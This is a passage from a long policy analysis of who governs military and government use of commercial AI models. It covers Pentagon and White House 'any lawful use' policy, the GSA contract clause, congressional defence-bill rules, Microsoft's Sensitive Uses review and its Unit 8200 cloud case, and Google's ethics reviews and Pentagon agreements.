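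Protest can work, as when Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its staff revolted (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). But that revolt required enough employees to know about the project. If only five people at a company are cleared to know about a programme, they cannot circulate a petition describing it. Unless the company lets them suspend the use or require an executive to decide on it, they may have little choice but to keep quiet or leave.

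## The case for leaving lawful uses to the government

Reviewing military uses in advance and hearing of them later both give an AI company some say over what the government does. The Pentagon's view is that a company can decide whether to sell a model, but after the sale the government should be free to use it for anything the law permits. A safety team could still test the model and report its faults, but it would have no authority over what the government used it for.

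### Who answers for the use of force

Voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war, Congress can cut off the money, and a court can try an officer who orders an unlawful strike. The public has no such control over an AI company's safety team. The team may have better judgment than the officials, but a rule that gives it a veto would also give one to companies with worse judgment. A developer whose owner disliked an ally could withhold its model from that ally's defence and call this a safety decision. People who welcomed Anthropic's two limits might not want every supplier to have the same power.

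A supplier's veto could also cut soldiers off from AI in the middle of an operation. For example, a filter might block a unit under fire from using a model to translate enemy radio traffic because the request looks like surveillance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) appeals to this fear when it promises that American forces can rely on AI "when it matters most". But as with missile defence, the danger comes from company decisions that take effect during the fighting, so this point supports deciding early more than it supports giving companies no say.

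Supporters also compare AI developers with aircraft makers, which do not choose missions. The comparison is partly right. Few people would want a bomber's builder to approve its targets, but the builder does tell the air force how fast the aircraft can safely fly and how much it can carry. Amodei's warning that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons resembles a limit of that kind. His objection to mass domestic surveillance is different, because a model might be very good at it.

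A company that builds a bomber knows what it is selling, but one that sells a language model for office work may learn two years later that a military team is using it to select targets. By then it is too late to refuse the sale. Refusing can now also harm a company's business, as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it held to its limits on how its models could be used.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, give the argument a more technical form. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six parts of any decision that AI supports:

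- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- when to update a model or return to an old version
- what the system refuses to do
- what records it keeps
- who approves the final action

A supplier can weaken that control without meaning any harm. It can write restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model's behaviour with an update, threaten to withdraw, or leave the customer unable to find out why the model refused a request. Over time, officers may start to treat the supplier's rules as their own. Wei and Shu propose making commercial models replaceable parts of a system in which the state owns the software that assigns tasks, applies limits, keeps logs and requires human approval. They suggest buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or left. The Pentagon did poorly on that test when it had to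 replace Anthropic.

The paper includes no experiment, and Wei and Shu withhold the details of how their design works. It is therefore more useful for explaining what dependence consists of than as evidence that their system would work. Their remedy also weakens the case for banning limits set by companies, because an army that can switch models quickly has less need to make every supplier promise never to refuse.

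### From a memo to presidential policy

Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 made this view department policy. Besides preferring models without restrictive usage policies, he gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until about 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Department of War contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) interpreted this language to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI. That position is coherent, because the law prohibits the same strikes whether an officer or software plans them.

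There is no clear public evidence that the under secretary issued a standard clause by the deadline. The Pentagon got much of what Hegseth wanted through individual deals, such as the one that gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Then, on 5 June, President Trump endorsed the principle behind the clause by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose addressees include the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon. Lyskawa's *Trump Signs Memo To Speed Up AI Use For National Security* (2026) reports that the memorandum bars companies from preventing the military from using their AI systems without approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show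 a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy.

Outside readers disagreed about whether the memorandum makes AI policy more cautious. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and an executive order from the same week. Both could be right if the government has become more cautious about what companies do with AI and less worried about what it does itself.

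### The civilian government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys commercial products for federal agencies, proposed even stronger terms in March 2026. The draft clause in its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government a licence to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would bar the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not require the supplier to retrain its model to comply.

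Under the same draft, the government would own everything its staff typed into the system and everything the system produced, including metadata and logs. The supplier could keep technical records such as processing times only if they revealed nothing about how the government used the system. "Eyes off" rules would bar the supplier's employees from reading government data except when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident.

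Together, these terms would have left a safety team with little to do at any stage. Suppose a federal police agency buys a translation service for visa forms and starts using it on protesters' private messages. The supplier could not have enforced a policy against this beforehand. Afterwards it could have counted the requests, but to read a sample and see what the agency was translating, a researcher would have had to show that an incident had occurred.

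The government has a legitimate interest in those logs. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, explains that patterns of use can show a supplier what an agency is working on and what it may want to buy next, which gives the supplier an unfair advantage in later bids. She thinks the government would address this better by limiting how suppliers use the data, with audits to back the limits, than by owning it. She also finds that the draft contradicts itself by demanding truthful answers while forbidding discretionary refusals. For example, a supplier may block medical questions because its model tends to answer them confidently and wrongly. An agency that insisted on fewer refusals could end up with a less reliable system.

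After industry objected, GSA published a new draft in June that limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause came into force on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Will does not list a return to the March licence among the final changes.

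The final clause still favours the government on the points that matter most to a safety team. It overrides any conflicting supplier policy, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A log showing that the police agency had moved from visa forms to protesters' messages would closely fit that definition. Firms that provide hosting, security or maintenance may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, so a safety team would have to persuade the agency that looking for misuse was necessary. GSA has yet to begin the formal rulemaking, which will give companies another chance to ask for clearer access.

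### The checks inside the Pentagon

The government has its own process for reviewing the use of AI in weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, and they can block a weapon at either stage. The Pentagon therefore accepts that some uses should require approval before deployment, and objects only to a supplier giving that approval.

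However, the directive leaves out much of what language models do. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if the officer has 20 seconds to review each one. The boundary is also in dispute. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a debate in which nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

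Military lawyers separately review each new weapon before the Pentagon buys it. They ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. This review works well for a shell, which does much the same thing every time. A general-purpose model may not count as a weapon. If it does, the version the lawyers examined could soon be out of date, since Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release.

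Testing should catch some of what the lawyers miss. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Hegseth's January memo weakened these checks without abolishing them. He listed testing, certification and security authorisations among the "blockers" to remove, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The public text does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the Barrier Removal Board can probably waive the approvals it requires, because the directive is department policy, not statute. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

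*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". Retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that would have to judge each exception. This is a serious problem for the democratic argument, because if suppliers drop their limits on the grounds that the government will manage the risks, the government needs enough skilled people to do so.

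The Pentagon may soon change the directive, which is its main policy on autonomous weapons. In June, Crowell & Moring expected it to do so under NSPM-11, "potentially radically changing" the American approach. The 2023 version was still in force that summer, and there is no clear sign that the Pentagon had replaced it by early December.

### What "lawful" leaves open

A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does, and few statutes deal specifically with military AI. The law of armed conflict applies whatever the technology, but a commander who reasonably relies on bad information can kill a family without committing a crime. If that information came from a model that mistranslates a local dialect, the strike may have been lawful even though the model was unfit for the job. A developer's safety team might find that fault, which lawyers cannot be expected to do.

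The government also interprets the laws that bind it. An agency's lawyers might conclude that it may buy phone location records from a data broker and use a model to profile everyone who attended a protest. If their opinion is secret, the protesters will not know that they have anything to challenge in court. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reports that NSPM-11 prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. These rules add little protection where the agency's lawyers have already declared the surveillance lawful. A later president can also withdraw Trump's memorandum, which replaced one that President Biden had issued less than two years before.

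Defenders of government authority can reply that weak laws are a reason to pass better ones. If Congress thinks agencies should never use AI to profile protesters, it can forbid all of them to do so, whichever company supplies the model. A company can only withhold its own model, and a rival may then take the contract. Voters can remove legislators who get the balance wrong, and legislative debates are mostly public, unlike negotiations between a company's sales team and a government contracting officer.

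I find no good answer to this as an account of where the rules should eventually come from.

This argument is much weaker as a reason for companies to drop their limits now, before Congress has written rules to replace them. A company's refusal does not stop Congress from legislating, and the government can still buy from another company.

### What Congress has done

Congress spent much of 2026 drafting such rules. In early June, several Democrats introduced bills on military AI, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban its use in targeting nuclear weapons. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would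 ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes how the text also draws on Senator Mark Kelly's work to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

The committee's text would write the Directive 3000.09 review into law, which would put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. The text would also ban using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it omits Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

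These rules would answer several criticisms of the Pentagon's own checks. They would do less about surveillance, where the committee's text is less specific than the rival Democratic bills. They would also rely on the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut. The committee itself supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had reached only the committee stage. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, mentions autonomous systems only as a technology to accelerate. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling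 for "robust guardrails" in the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the two chambers' compromise, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. Its title on research and testing includes sections on autonomy in unmanned ships and a repository for test data, but no section heading there mentions autonomous weapons or human judgment over the use of force. The Senate committee's rules could still appear elsewhere in the bill. Congress had not enacted the bill by that date, so a company negotiating with the Pentagon in early December could not rely on the new rules to replace its own limits.

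## Microsoft: review of sensitive uses, and the Israeli military case

Congress has not yet written rules on military AI, so much depends on the rules AI companies set for themselves. Microsoft has reviewed risky uses of AI before deployment since the late 2010s, but in 2025 it learned from a newspaper that the Israeli military might be breaking Microsoft's terms. Microsoft's decisions also affect other developers, because the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

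Microsoft calls its process Sensitive Uses review. It is separate from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft shares with OpenAI and which deals with model releases.

### From referral to decision

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) sets out three criteria for referring a case. Staff must refer an AI system if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
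- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as cameras in public spaces might do to the right of assembly

Because the criteria include misuse, staff are supposed to consider how a customer could use a system as well as how the customer promises to use it.

The process covers military customers. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other businesses, gives life-or-death military decisions and some uses in policing as examples of sensitive uses. But referral depends on the use rather than the customer, so Microsoft may not need to review an assistant that an army buys for writing spreadsheets, but it should review a model that an army wants to use to rank targets.

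The training page describes how Microsoft handles a case. An employee, who may be a salesperson, submits it through a central tool. The case first goes to a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who promotes the company's AI rules in that part of the business. The champ works with the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that runs the programme, to gather facts, assess the likely effects on people and look for earlier decisions on similar cases. According to Microsoft's 2023 report *Governing AI*, leaders appoint these champs inside product, engineering and sales teams. A champ in a sales team should hear about a deal early, but may also want the team to win it.

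Harder cases used to go to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics, then to the full committee, and finally to the company's senior leaders, who decided novel, high-impact cases. The Office of Responsible AI has since taken over the programme. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a review team with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law, international relations and other fields. The team can also consult a panel of experts from elsewhere in the company, including human rights specialists.

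Reviewers can set conditions. The 2025 report describes software that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them.

Teams that receive these conditions must follow them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, which the company released in 2022 and has since rewritten, told teams to follow any additional requirements from a review. It is less clear whether the reviewers can refuse a use outright. *Aether Committee* is an account of the programme's origins that Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who co-founded the committee, gives on his website. It describes a review before deployment with "potential gating" and says the company declined or limited some customer engagements as a result. On the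 training page, however, Microsoft says that it has "advised" teams not to proceed with certain projects.

The reviewers therefore seem to have more power than advisers whom managers must listen to but can ignore, though senior leaders make the final decision on the hardest cases. Microsoft does not appear to have published a rule that a disputed sale must wait until a named executive overrules the reviewers. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether a sales team could go ahead over the reviewers' objection.

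Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also defines "restricted" and "unsupported" uses, which have separate rules. A restricted use is one that the Office of Responsible AI has already put specific limits on, so staff can look up the rule. For example, Microsoft created new restricted uses to avoid building systems for practices that the European Union's AI Act bans. An unsupported use is one that Microsoft can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. The "unsupported" label is a warning and does not by itself forbid the use.

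One use can fall under more than one of these headings. Suppose Microsoft tested a translation service on business letters, and an army uses it to translate intercepted phone calls. The use may be unsupported, because nobody tested the service on slang or bad phone lines. It is also sensitive, because a mistake could get someone killed. It is restricted only if the Office of Responsible AI has written a rule about it.

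### What the figures leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The product and feature reviews covered what Microsoft was about to release, so they resemble model release reviews more than reviews of a particular customer's plans.

Many of the 450 also concerned Microsoft's own products, such as a health chatbot and an assistant that sends emails and schedules meetings. Nearly 30% of the 450, or about 130, involved custom systems Microsoft was building for customers. About 21% of those custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10% for financial services. That leaves about 90 custom projects in fields Microsoft does not identify, and any number of them could be military.

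In its account of the programme, Microsoft does not say how many cases it refused, how many it changed or how many involved armed forces. The 450 reviews could therefore come from a demanding process or from one that approves almost everything. The number of refusals alone would not show which, because good reviewers may fix a proposal instead of rejecting it, and sales staff may drop hopeless ideas before submitting them. A count of how often reviewers required a substantial change and how often managers overrode them would be more useful, and is close to the yearly count that Alex Turner proposes.

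The figures also cannot include cases that staff failed to refer. A salesperson who thinks of a contract as ordinary cloud storage, for example, may never submit it. Staff do use the system, though, and the company has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest year.

### A request from the police

In its best-documented refusal, Microsoft rejected a California law enforcement agency's request to put face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The company's president, Brad Smith, disclosed the decision on 16 April 2019, as Voice of America's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* reported. Smith said the agency wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019), Microsoft concluded that officers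 would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning disproportionately often, because developers had trained the technology mostly on pictures of white men.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* connects this refusal to the Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft's training page describes what appears to be the same case. The agency had proposed identifying drivers at traffic stops, checking prisoners in, and verifying their identities as they moved around a prison. The reviewers rejected the use at traffic stops but allowed a trial inside the prison. They required human control of the system, staff training, and a promise that the agency would come back to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

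The two accounts differ slightly. Smith described a rejection, while according to the training page, the customer dropped the plan to use the technology in traffic stops after Microsoft explained the problems. In either case, the review separated a dangerous use from less dangerous ones and stopped it before officers had scanned anyone, which is what supporters of pre-deployment review hope for. Microsoft later made the decision a general rule. By 2024, its terms for one AI service barred police anywhere from using it to identify people in real time with body or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

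The reviewers had a large advantage because the agency had asked Microsoft to develop the system and so had to explain what it was for. A customer that rents storage and ready-made AI services can start using them without giving such an explanation.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, from Microsoft. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems. This resembles the hypothetical case in earlier sections, in which an army puts intercepted messages through a translation service.

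After employees and members of the public raised concerns, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The investigators interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems that other companies supplied.

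Fifty-nine shareholders filed a proposal on 1 July asking Microsoft to report how well its human rights checks detected misuse by customers such as armed forces, according to *Risky Business* (2025), a briefing supporting the proposal.

On 6 August, The Guardian published much more specific allegations. In *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians made each day in Gaza and the West Bank. They wrote that the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a segregated area of the cloud. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* adds that the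 system began operating in 2022 and kept its data in the Netherlands and Ireland.

Sources told the reporters that Unit 8200 had used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza. According to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), they also said the military had used stored information to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killing them after the fact.

Microsoft opened a second inquiry on 15 August, this time under the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators never opened the stored files. Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation because it has promised to protect their privacy. The recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's data centres, so the obstacle was this promise rather than the lack of access that an air-gapped network or a customer's own server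 would present.

The investigators looked instead at Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry, but he did not name the products. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

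Microsoft's public wording was more cautious than its reported message to the customer. According to Davies and Abraham's *Israel/OPT* (2025), Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. Smith told staff only that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting. Since nobody at Microsoft had examined the recordings, the company could not confirm what they contained or how the military had used them.

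### Finding out three years later

The case offers some support for acting after deployment. Microsoft disabled the services only 50 days after the article, without cutting off the ministry altogether. It did not read any of the customer's files, which suggests that billing and storage records can be enough to confirm a specific suspicion.

But if the reports are right, Unit 8200 had been using the system for about three years by then. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians but did not prevent it. The suspension also did not destroy the recordings. Microsoft cites public reporting that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform.

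Microsoft also depended on outsiders to find the problem. Smith thanked The Guardian, saying that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), likewise concludes that Microsoft acted because of journalism and the legal review that followed, not because of whistleblowing or criticism from its staff. The first inquiry shows that a company may find little when it asks a general question. The second began with an allegation about a particular unit, a type of data and where the unit stored it. A safety team that relied on later notice would need equally specific information, and it cannot count on a newspaper to provide it.

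An earlier review might have done better. If Davies and Abraham's account is correct, Microsoft knew before the system started that a military surveillance agency wanted a separate area of its cloud. A reviewer could have asked what the agency intended to store there and refused to proceed without an answer, though the agency might have lied.

The Sensitive Uses process may not have been the right place to review the contract. The Responsible AI Standard applied to AI systems, and storing audio files does not obviously involve one. Under the Standard, teams were supposed to recheck their systems at least once a year, but it covered what Microsoft had built, not what customers later did with it. The reported meeting with Nadella raises another difficulty, because reviewers who can only advise senior leaders have little chance of stopping a deal that the chief executive already supports.

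### The changes Microsoft promised in 2026

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It also promised changes in five areas, some of them at Covington's suggestion:

- stronger checks before it signs national security contracts
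- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how it applies them when a project or political situation changes
- clearer guidance for staff on what customers may do and when to escalate a question
- more ways for staff to report concerns

The promise about contracts is the most relevant to pre-deployment review, but it is vague. Microsoft already had a process for examining national security deals before signing, and says a team is finding ways to apply it "efficiently" while improving its human rights checks. Microsoft does not say whether that process examined the arrangement with Unit 8200, or what went wrong if it did. It also does not say which deals will qualify, whether the Office of Responsible AI will take part, or whether the reviewers will be able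 to stop a contract. If they cannot, Microsoft might have approved the same deal sooner under a faster process.

The periodic reviews could help with customers whose work changes after they sign a contract. Microsoft says it will follow an "evolving scope of work", and its human rights team is re-examining what should trigger extra checks. A sharp rise in an intelligence agency's data storage would be a sensible trigger, because Microsoft can see it in its own records.

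Microsoft employees can now report concerns, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. But engineers on a secret project may hold clearances from the customer's government that stop them from reporting what they have seen. Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026) highlights the change in how Microsoft oversees employees with such clearances. So far, the company has promised them clearer guidance on the rules, but this may only show them how much they have to keep from the company.

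The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that Microsoft's summary also leaves out the staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary. According to IHRB, the general manager and senior members of the governance department left, and Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French business. If local managers had known more about the project than headquarters did, this change in oversight could matter more than a new form. IHRB also reports that Amnesty International welcomed the suspension but wanted Microsoft to examine all its contracts for surveillance and AI equipment in Israel. Microsoft says it will describe its progress in its regular human rights reports, where it could also disclose how many national security deals its reviewers have changed or stopped.

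## Google: ethics reviews and a contract without a veto

In 2026, Microsoft promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts. Google's cloud division was already reviewing some AI deals "well before they are signed" by 2020, as Frey (2020) explained in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*. In February 2026, Google left a Pentagon drone contest after an ethics review. About eleven weeks later, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for any lawful purpose, reportedly with no right to veto the Pentagon's lawful decisions.

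### A ban on weapons, and how it ended

When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders required that nobody use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts*. But DeepMind's technology became part of the software that Google's cloud division sells to governments, and by 2024 the customers included Israel's Ministry of Defense. A DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

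In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The controversy then led Google to publish company-wide AI Principles, which listed "applications we will not pursue". These included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, credits the principles with Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

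The list did not rule out military customers. According to The Next Web, Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract in December 2022. It had also signed Project Nimbus in 2021, a $1.2 billion deal with Israel that it shares with Amazon. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But even though Google's ban on weapons was still in force when it signed, the contract would have prevented it from cutting off an Israeli agency if a reviewer later found that the agency was misusing the service.

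Google removed the list in February 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change on the grounds that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks for companies to follow.

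Turner says Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. That is hard to accept. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer who objected to a weapons project could point to a rule. Under the revised text, the reviewer has to persuade colleagues, some of whom may want the sale, that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Still, the old list might not have stopped the 2026 agreement. Injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose, and Google could have argued that a general-purpose model, like the cloud storage it was already selling to the Pentagon, was not a weapon. Reviewers could at least have cited the list to demand that the contract exclude weapons.

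### Who reviewed, and when

To apply the principles, Google created a review process in which a responsible innovation team made the first assessments, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of executives took the hardest cases, according to 9to5Google. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes reviewers weighing a technology's benefits and harms, consulting earlier decisions as precedents, and deciding whether Google should pursue it. The executives also made decisions that might affect several products.

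The cloud division had two committees of its own, with names borrowed from soft drinks. A Reuters report carried by NDTV in 2021 and Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, show how they and the executive council divided the work:

- Iced Tea examined products that Google Cloud might sell to many customers. It blocked 13 emotions that a face-reading tool was going to recognise.
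- Lemonaid examined AI systems that a particular customer wanted Google to build. Its members were about 20 managers, engineers and social scientists.
- The Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ruled on questions for the whole company, such as whether new services should read emotions at all.

In October 2020, Lemonaid voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, because a system trained on past loans might repeat past discrimination. It then told sales staff to skip all deals related to creditworthiness until researchers had dealt with the problem. Google had expected that market to be worth billions of dollars a year. The reviewers had ruled on a category of use in advance, which suggests they had more than an advisory role, though it is unclear whether a senior executive could have overruled them.

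But an army could buy an approved product off the shelf without Lemonaid reviewing what the army wanted it for. Frey wrote that Google Cloud reviewed deals "involving custom work above and beyond our generally available products". Google had already assessed its standard products, so it saw less need to examine each buyer. Iced Tea's reviewers did think about how bad customers in general might misuse a product. When Google considered software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment, for example, reviewers worried that a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents.

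In 2019 Google also appointed an outside advisory council of eight people to consider questions such as whether the company should use AI to improve military drones. Google shut it down about a week later, after a dispute over one member's social views, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

The process has since changed. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases, and other forums that review applications. A council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements them. These bodies review what Google launches, which is closer to reviewing a model release than to examining what a particular army plans to do. Google says it also reviews public-sector contracts, but it does not appear to have published who reviews them, whether the review must finish before Google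 signs, or whether the reviewers can stop a deal.

### Leaving the drone contest

The $100 million drone contest, which OpenAI joined in a limited role, was easy to recognise as weapons work. According to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*, the Pentagon wanted software that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of systems such as drones. Later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination".

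The Pentagon selected Google's proposal, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by reporters for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), but Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company had decided "not to pursue a bid" so that it could focus on work where its models are most effective. They did not address questions about the ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which republished the full report.

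Google might have found the project both objectionable and not worth the engineers it would need, or it might have preferred not to tell the Pentagon that it had moral objections. The records show that Google withdrew after the review, but not who the reviewers were, what they recommended, or whether managers had to follow their advice.

Google decided to withdraw in February, and on 27 April hundreds of employees sent a letter opposing military work. The letter therefore cannot explain the decision, although SlashGear places the withdrawal after it. Several employees who had worked on the drone proposal were disappointed by the withdrawal, which suggests that the objection came from elsewhere in the company.

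The review came late by the standard of the earlier sections, since Google had already bid. But Google had not begun to build the system, so the review was still early enough to prevent any harm. Withdrawing also had fairly minor consequences, because the Pentagon had other contestants and Google lost only a chance at part of the prize.

Anthropic entered the same contest but was not selected. It had concluded that its proposal did not cross its red line on fully autonomous weapons. A company that reviews projects one at a time can therefore turn down work that a company with a published red line would accept. The disadvantage is that nobody outside Google can predict what it will turn down.

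### The wording of the April agreement

Google signed the classified agreement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract, and Google described it as an extension of an agreement from the previous November. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Neither side has published the contract, so most of what outsiders know about its wording comes from the news site The Information.

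According to that reporting, the two sides agreed in the contract that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

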